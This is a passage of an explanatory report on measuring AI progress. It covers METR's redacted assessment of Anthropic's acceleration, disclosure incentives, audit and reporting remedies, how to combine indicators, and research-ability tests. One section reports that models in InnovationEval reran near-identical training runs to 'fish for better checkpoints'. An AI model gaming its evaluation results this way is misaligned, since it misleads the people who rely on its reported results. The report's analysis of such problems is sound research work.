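| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using redacted evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumed spacing of the scale. If a point near the top of the scale represented only 60% as much improvement as one lower down, the recent 29 points would equal about 17 earlier ones, and the acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to 1.2. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a much smaller acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks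 are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least reliable.

If the recent pace is about the same in both comparisons, the 1.4 figure for all developers implies that the industry's earlier pace was about 21 points a year, compared with Anthropic's 15. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their earlier scores exaggerated their progress and 1.4 is too low.

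In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a third explanation, that Anthropic's speed-up may come from the same improvement in training that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also about doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be credited with Anthropic's.

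This fits the public scores well and would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other developers are included. METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace stayed high in 2026. A better training method could keep progress at a new, faster rate without help from AI. The training data that might settle the question are among the things Anthropic shared with METR but not with the public.

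The scores of unreleased models are evidence against the explanation that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Public models alone left that explanation open, but the later internal models kept up the faster pace, and adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had already published, to about 1.9. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's chart quite well. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but these scores don't show whether the factor is 1.5 or 2.

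### How much of it came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but described this as a subjective judgment with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

METR reasoned partly by elimination. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which ruled out the most obvious cause other than AI. Hiring is harder to rule out, since one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted version.

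Taken literally, the 80% means that AI's contribution was smaller than the headline figure. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total acceleration was only 1.3, and 2.1 if it was 3.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The rough rule from the earlier discussion of research speed-up raises the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, which would turn a factor of 12 into almost 4, twice what METR found.

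Cotra argues that the two numbers can be reconciled. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and experiments, and if these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times as much. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. Its match with the staff poll is weak evidence, because small changes to the assumptions change the estimate several-fold, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

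AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

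### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

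Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted information had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their own work. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Even an unredacted version would have left some questions open. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same records.

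For a reader who can't see the records, METR's conclusion is useful mostly to the extent that METR would have reached a different one if the facts had been different. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. If a team like METR's would reach its conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the reader should become 75% confident. Publishing the evidence could raise or lower that confidence a great deal.

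There are some reasons to think it would have. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result did not simply confirm what they already believed. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. However, METR depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations but receives free tokens from companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

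### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's companion review shows how public and private accounts of the same estimate can differ. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed its research was not moving twice as fast.

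In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly 2 than as less than 2.

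The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic had reasons to suspect that the true figure was lower. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of 1.2, and a reader preparing for a rapid acceleration would treat 1.2 and 1.97 very differently. The public version also left out that Anthropic wasn't confident of being below 2, which the private version included.

The factor of 1.97 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Because 1.97 is so close to two and has a wide margin of error, it does not establish that a company is below the threshold. METR thought the July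 models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same week METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had probably already met the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published, including internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. After METR criticized the report's evidence, Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote a second review of the expected revision. METR published both reviews and advised people to read the first, so readers can see what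 the company said before METR criticized it.

### Why companies disclose, withhold and select

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a chart of which training methods gave the largest gains would be valuable to a competitor. Publishing it might also make AI more dangerous by helping every developer go faster, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down. Outsiders can't tell which concern motivated a redaction, because a company would redact the same material for either reason. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a description of a training method than for a single number such as 1.97, from which a rival could learn very little.

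Having investors gives a company reasons both to publicize its AI progress and to play it down. METR's assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in an offering that Chan and Huamani wrote could be the largest ever. Faster progress makes a company look more valuable, but a warning that AI is speeding up its own development may attract regulation. Investors can also sue over a misleading securities filing, so a company has reason to mention a risk there even if it would rather not discuss it elsewhere.

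Regulation and companies' own safety policies can give them a reason to report a low number. If reaching a factor of 2 brings extra duties, a company gains from reporting 1.9. A company that wants rules for the whole industry may instead gain from reporting a high number, because it makes the danger look urgent. Anthropic had both reasons in 2026, when its own policy set a threshold at 2 and its chief executive was campaigning for a slower pace. Nothing published shows that either reason influenced its wording in August. Still, outsiders cannot correct for a company's errors by assuming they are always in the same direction.

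Candor can also damage a company's reputation. After Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations, The Next Web published a story titled *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company with the same lapse and no risk report would have avoided the story. Some readers, though, give credit for honesty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had revealed a lot it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and he came away with a moderately better opinion of it. He made this conditional on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which he could not check.

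Selective reporting is harder to detect than secrecy because every published figure can be accurate. Suppose a company tracks five indicators of research speed-up, with values of 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4. It could publish the first two to calm regulators or the last two to impress investors without making a false statement. To detect this, readers would need to know in advance which indicators the company had promised to report.

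A company's silence proves little, because even a company with nothing to hide may keep quiet to protect its methods. If companies could prove a low figure without any downside, those with low figures would publish them, and outsiders would assume the worst about the rest.

### What each remedy would let outsiders check

By September 2026, major AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, but access alone does not make the results useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this central difficulty that month, and METR's experience in the following weeks supports the distinction between access and evidence. Remedies differ in whether they give more information to evaluators, regulators or the public.

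| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Everyone, but the company chooses what to publish | Anthropic and OpenAI publish some internal figures |
| Evaluators with deep access | The evaluators; the public gets their conclusions | METR has employee-like access at Anthropic |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Auditors chosen by the companies | Six companies have until December 31 to hire them |
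| Confidential reports to government | Officials | California requires summaries of some risks from internal use |
| Legal duties to report serious incidents | Officials, with limited publication | In force in California and the EU; due to start in New York on January 1, 2027 |

Voluntary publication is the quickest remedy and the only one that lets any reader check the figures. It has revealed more than skeptics expected, including the existence of an unreleased model that Anthropic did not plan to sell. It is also the easiest remedy to stop, because a company can publish an indicator while it looks good and drop it later. That would ruin the time series even if every number in it was right.

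Deep access addresses selective disclosure, provided the evaluator chooses what to examine. Anthropic's terms for METR changed within a few weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. In November METR had seen far more and was free to publish its main conclusions, but most of its best evidence was redacted. The November document was harder to check despite the better terms, because METR had learned things that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

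Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newest arrangement, announced on October 15, when the November assessment was nearly finished. METR gets access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve, because an evaluator that specializes in internal data can't do its job if companies stop providing the data.

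Even an independent evaluator with full access could be misled. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It would help to give a second team the same records, because outsiders could compare the two teams' conclusions without the records being revealed to competitors. The company could also agree to publish redacted evidence after a fixed delay. At the current pace, many training secrets will probably lose most of their commercial value within a year or two, and outsiders could then check METR's judgments against the evidence, much as economists check early estimates against later figures.

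Comparing companies would also help, because one company's number can't show whether the whole industry is speeding up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and METR stated that, except where noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the report was about agents escaping control and did not measure how fast each company was improving its models.

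Auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would extend outside scrutiny to more companies. The Accord ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

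Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors check accounts against detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt. No such rules exist for research speed-up, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of method. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated its figure as it said it did, but judging whether the figure is right would take work much more like METR's research. Auditors can do more with clearly defined figures, such as the share of computing power spent on safety, which is the check that Anthropic dropped.

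Companies could report confidentially to government without helping competitors. Officials could compare several companies and, unlike METR, act on what they learned. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. A subpoena would reveal the state of one company at one time, whereas a nowcast needs figures defined the same way every quarter. Confidential reports would also leave the public relying on officials' judgment instead of METR's, and officials would need enough technical staff to notice when a company's summary was misleading.

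California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply.

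None of these three laws requires a company to publish how much AI is speeding up its research, so they would do little to reveal a figure like 1.97. A research speed-up is not an incident, and a company that considers the resulting risk low could summarize its assessment for California in a sentence. The EU's rules mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover one that only the developer's own researchers use.

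California's law requires a large developer that removes trade secrets from the safety documents it must publish to describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full version for five years. If the rule also applied to outside assessments, every evaluator would have the right to tell readers where evidence was missing, which METR had to negotiate for. An investigator could also later compare the public wording with the original.

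## Combining measurements that disagree

Even if companies published everything, some measurements would still contradict each other. For example, METR's time horizons of about a working week are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A nowcaster can average such figures, trust one of them, or decide that they measure different things.

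### A model of something hidden

Economists often combine indicators with a state-space model, which treats the quantity they want to know as hidden and the published figures as noisy signs of it. The simplest version for AI has two equations:

capability this month = capability last month + growth + noise

indicator = factor × capability + error

Growth is the usual monthly gain in capability, and the noise allows a month's gain to be larger or smaller than usual. Each indicator has its own error and its own factor for converting capability into its units.

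Every month, the analyst uses the first equation to predict capability, then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurements. Each figure's weight is its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error (the typical size of its error), so halving the standard error quadruples the weight.

The ECI can serve as an example. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The strongest models of mid-2026 have 90% intervals of about 3 points either way, so their standard errors are about 2 points. Suppose last month's estimate was 160 with a standard error of 1.5, and the monthly noise is typically 1 point. The prediction for this month is 161.2, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8. If a new model then scores 164, the combined estimate is:

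(161.2 ÷ 1.8² + 164 ÷ 2²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1.8² + 1 ÷ 2²) = 162.5

The estimate moves a little less than halfway from the prediction to the new score, and its standard error falls to 1.3. In a month with no new scores, the estimate would still rise to 161.2, but with more uncertainty.

Real indicators can differ greatly in precision. Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, or more than three months of progress at the recent pace. The same model's ECI score has a standard error of about one point, or less than a month of progress. Weighting the two by precision would make the ECI count about 16 times as much.

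That would be a mistake if the ECI measured the wrong thing. A measurement is precise if repeating it would give nearly the same result, so a precise test of an unimportant skill also gets a large weight.

The factors are also difficult to estimate because there is no official figure to fit them to. Analysts have to infer them from how the indicators move together, so anything the indicators share, including error, becomes part of the capability estimate. The model also assumes that capability has a consistent unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has one, which would make the size of each estimated change less reliable than its direction.

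### Two benchmarks can be worth little more than one

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent. If two indicators have the same standard error, σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

standard error of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

With σ at 0.4 and independent errors, the average has a standard error of 0.28. If the errors correlate at 0.8, it is 0.38, so the second indicator has added almost nothing. More indicators of the same kind hardly help:

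| What the analyst combines | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One benchmark | 0.40 |
| Two benchmarks with independent errors | 0.28 |
| Two benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Ten benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Two correlated benchmarks and one independent measure with a standard error of 0.6 | 0.32 |

Even with a thousand such benchmarks, the standard error would still be about 0.36 (0.4 × √0.8). Adding one independent measure reduces the standard error more than adding eight benchmarks does, even though that measure is less precise than any of the benchmarks.

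AI benchmarks probably have strongly correlated errors, because most consist of the checkable tasks that companies train their models on most heavily. If models improve faster on these tasks than on other work, nearly every benchmark will overstate overall progress at the same time.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon began rising 40% faster that October. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* raises the concern that METR tested only programming, on which companies concentrate, and uses the ECI as a check. Because the ECI covers more subjects and also accelerated, METR's own mistakes, such as wrong human completion times, are less likely to have produced the acceleration. But the ECI does much less to rule out a speed-up confined to checkable work, since it also consists largely of such work.

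Nobody can calculate the correlation between the errors without knowing the true values, so an analyst has to assume a figure and should try several. If the conclusion holds only when the correlation is below 0.3, it probably isn't reliable.

### Naam's comparison

Companies' records of their own work are a good candidate for a more independent measure. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used them in November 2026 to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He had made a skeptic's case about recursive self-improvement two months earlier in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

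For the benchmark side, Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR time horizons. Models with higher ECI scores tend to have longer horizons, so an analyst can convert one into the other even for a model that METR has not tested. The data on real work came from OpenAI's November report and, for Google, from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Naam then compared the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time:

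| Benchmark or scenario | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the ECI, matched by model | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate from the ECI for the best AI on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The matched comparison is the fairest test of benchmarks. *AI 2027* is a scenario about the future written in 2025, so its row tests a forecast. The ratios in the September 1 row are about four times the matched ones and partly reflect which model's score Naam used.

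The 26.7-hour figure also looks too long. In METR's new tests, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%. This is a good reason to agree with critics that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this comparison. But even 7 hours is 35 times as long as 12 minutes, so a better conversion would not close the gap.

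The twelve-minute figure and OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern" can both be true, although they also seem to conflict. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some three-day tasks with a person directing it and still fail more than one in five half-hour tasks when nobody helps.

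### Half the time or four times in five

Much of the dispute depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's success rates for two groups of tasks, with assumed typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, are enough for a rough calculation with METR's formula.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
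| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. They barely grew in seven months, which supports Naam's claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, a doubling time of five months, which is between METR's older figure of seven months and its recent one of 3.6.

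The 80% figures are also much less reliable and shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, even though the agents had done worse. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much better estimate.

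METR's tests showed a similar pattern in early 2026. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon had jumped above the old trend line, while its 80% time horizon was roughly on it. One reader cited METR staff who suspected that measurement noise had raised the 50% estimates for recent models. If reliability really is improving more slowly than peak performance, the difference would appear on benchmarks as well as in companies' records.

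The relevant threshold depends on the work. One commenter on the post argued that users need a high success rate when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. If a researcher can check a result in a minute, a 50% success rate may be enough, because the agent can try again.

### What an hour means on each side

A benchmark designer chooses tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Naam calls this a selection bias toward cut-and-dried tasks, and credits METR with understanding and working on the problem. OpenAI's researchers delegate work they need done, including vague requests and tasks involving undocumented code. But they choose what to delegate, so the agents' tasks are not a fair sample of research either.

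The hours also differ, because METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume someone who knows the project, each of its hours contains more work. If a newcomer would take three times as long, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale. An agent's lack of background knowledge is more than a difference in units, though, because it limits what the agent can do.

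Scoring can matter more than either. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues, using tests written by the projects' maintainers. It passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that the project could have accepted without changes. With so small a sample, the true share of acceptable submissions could have been as high as 18%, and the model is now old. But the result shows that automatic tests can greatly overstate how much of the work is finished. OpenAI's measure is stricter than a test suite in one way, since the agent must finish without human intervention. It may be too strict, because an impatient researcher might step in when the agent would have succeeded alone.

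Critics also pointed out that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really in someone else's system, or to make a bad idea work. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, because its human times mostly come from people who succeeded. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 78 minutes. The horizon changes this much because an 80% success rate allows only 20% of tasks to fail, and impossible tasks could account for most of those failures.

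Another objection was that Anthropic, which Naam's data don't cover, might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Closing the factor-of-33 gap would take a lead of five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic's unreleased models were probably about two months ahead of its public ones.

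### How much of the dispute is about facts

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from using the word "horizon" for two quantities. One is how long a well-specified task an AI can do, measured by the time newcomers take, when someone has checked that the task is possible. The other is how long a task an agent can finish without help in ordinary work, measured by a company's estimate. If 15% of the company's tasks are impossible and newcomers take three times as long as insiders, these two differences account for a factor of about 6, which leaves a factor of 5.5 unexplained. Both assumptions are guesses, but neither is extreme.

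Naam seems to be right that agents do much worse on messy work than on clean work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own real work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met its standard for employees. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on estimates of hours. However, a model counts as failing whether it falls just short of the standard or far short of it.

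It is harder to tell whether real work is improving more slowly than benchmark scores. OpenAI's figures support opposite conclusions at 50% and 80%, and they cover only seven months, during which researchers may have changed what they delegated.

Forecasters disagree with Naam mainly about what follows from the gap. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*. A forecaster can accept that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter and still use the trend if the ratio stays constant. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, those on real work would then reach any given length 18 months after those on the benchmark. If the ratio is growing, as Naam argues, the delay grows too.

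A short horizon at work also doesn't imply that AI contributes little. *METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that models would need horizons of about six months to double the pace of AI companies' research. By October, when the best horizons were around a week, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Researchers can run many agents at once and discard their failures, so AI can speed up research a great deal without being reliable. However, this evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's redacted records, while Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google.

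A company could settle much of the dispute by picking 200 delegated tasks at random, having employees attempt them without AI, and having reviewers judge the employees' and agents' results by the same standard. This would show how long the tasks take without AI and how many are impossible. It would be expensive, because employees would spend weeks on work that agents had already attempted.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

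Two tests of AI's research ability, both published in October 2026, seem to contradict each other even more directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 recruited experts.

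*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models had to do a whole research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

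Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of Sol's method that followed the task's rules achieved only 15%, apparently by copying earlier techniques that Sol had access to.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone who runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result will, on average, report a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. Such errors always inflate the result, so averaging many reports from models would not remove them, and Owen and Bye had to check every result.

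Both tests can be right because they cover different parts of research. TasteVal gave the models a question and a coding agent, whereas InnovationEval also required them to find a promising idea, implement it and notice when it wasn't working. If a project had five steps and an AI did each one well enough 80% of the time, it would get through all five only 33% of the time. A model can also fall short when it already has the idea. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorized the human method from its training data and partly rebuilt it, but still scored below the original.

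The human standards differ as well. TasteVal compares a model with experts who attempted the same tasks, while Epoch AI compares it with a published invention, and researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. Many good researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match the invention, so a score of 15% doesn't show that Sol is worse than a typical researcher.

Opus 5.5 is also newer than Sol and Fable 5, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their test had doubled about every three months. On that trend, a model three months older would be only about 1.15 times as efficient as the best experts. InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, so it can't show whether models would do equally badly on others.

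*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another test with a similar name, suggests that "research taste" isn't a single ability either. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Judging a proposal requires predicting whether the research will be worthwhile, whereas someone choosing experiments can use the results to correct a poor choice.

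It would make little sense to average these results into one score for research ability. A state-space model can instead track two hidden quantities:

indicator = a × skill at checkable tasks + b × skill at open-ended research + error

METR's older programming tests would have a large *a* and a small *b*, and InnovationEval would have the reverse. The analyst would then report two nowcasts. The one for open-ended research would have a much wider interval, because one human invention and 92 pairs of proposals provide far less data than dozens of benchmarks. Choosing *a* and *b* would still require judgment, since a test such as TasteVal draws on both skills in unknown proportions.

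## Whether decisions can rest on present measurements without forecasts

Even an accurate nowcast helps only people who can respond in time. Someone planning from nowcasts alone would prepare for AI as it is now and revise the plans as AI changes, without having to settle when AGI will arrive. But laws, security systems and trained inspectors take months or years to put in place, and AI improves in the meantime.

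### The record of AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, maintains one of the most detailed forecasting models. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, to about 2032. The change came more from improvements to the model, mainly in how it represents AI speeding up AI research, than from new evidence about AI. A government that had scheduled its preparations around the earlier date would have had to reschedule them largely because the model had been revised.

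The range of forecast dates is also very wide. Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Forecasts of AGI differ even in their median dates. Academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, while prediction markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030.

So far, forecasts that once seemed extreme have held up better than cautious ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts expected too little progress, and the public and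 superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) expected even less.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard math benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
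| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. But not everything went faster than expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

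The five misses in the table share a cause, so they are less damning than five separate errors and closer to one large one. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, a mistake that would throw off forecasts of math, programming and time horizons together.

These forecasts were wrong partly because the forecasters misjudged how fast AI was already improving, so better estimates of current progress would have improved them. But the record doesn't support waiting for more evidence, because most of the errors were underestimates of progress, which leave people less time to prepare.

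### Rules that need no date

An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the safeguards a developer must have in place if a model acquires it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky explains the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Like his nearcasts, these commitments don't specify dates.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. Restrictions would apply if a malicious person had a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of succeeding with the model's help. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The company could offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and it would have to make theft of the model by terrorists very unlikely. A company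 that couldn't meet both conditions would not be allowed even to store the model.

People can accept the rule whether they expect this capability next year or never. Those who expect it next year think the rule will bring safeguards soon, and those who never expect it think the rule will cost little more than the testing. Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other capabilities could serve as triggers.

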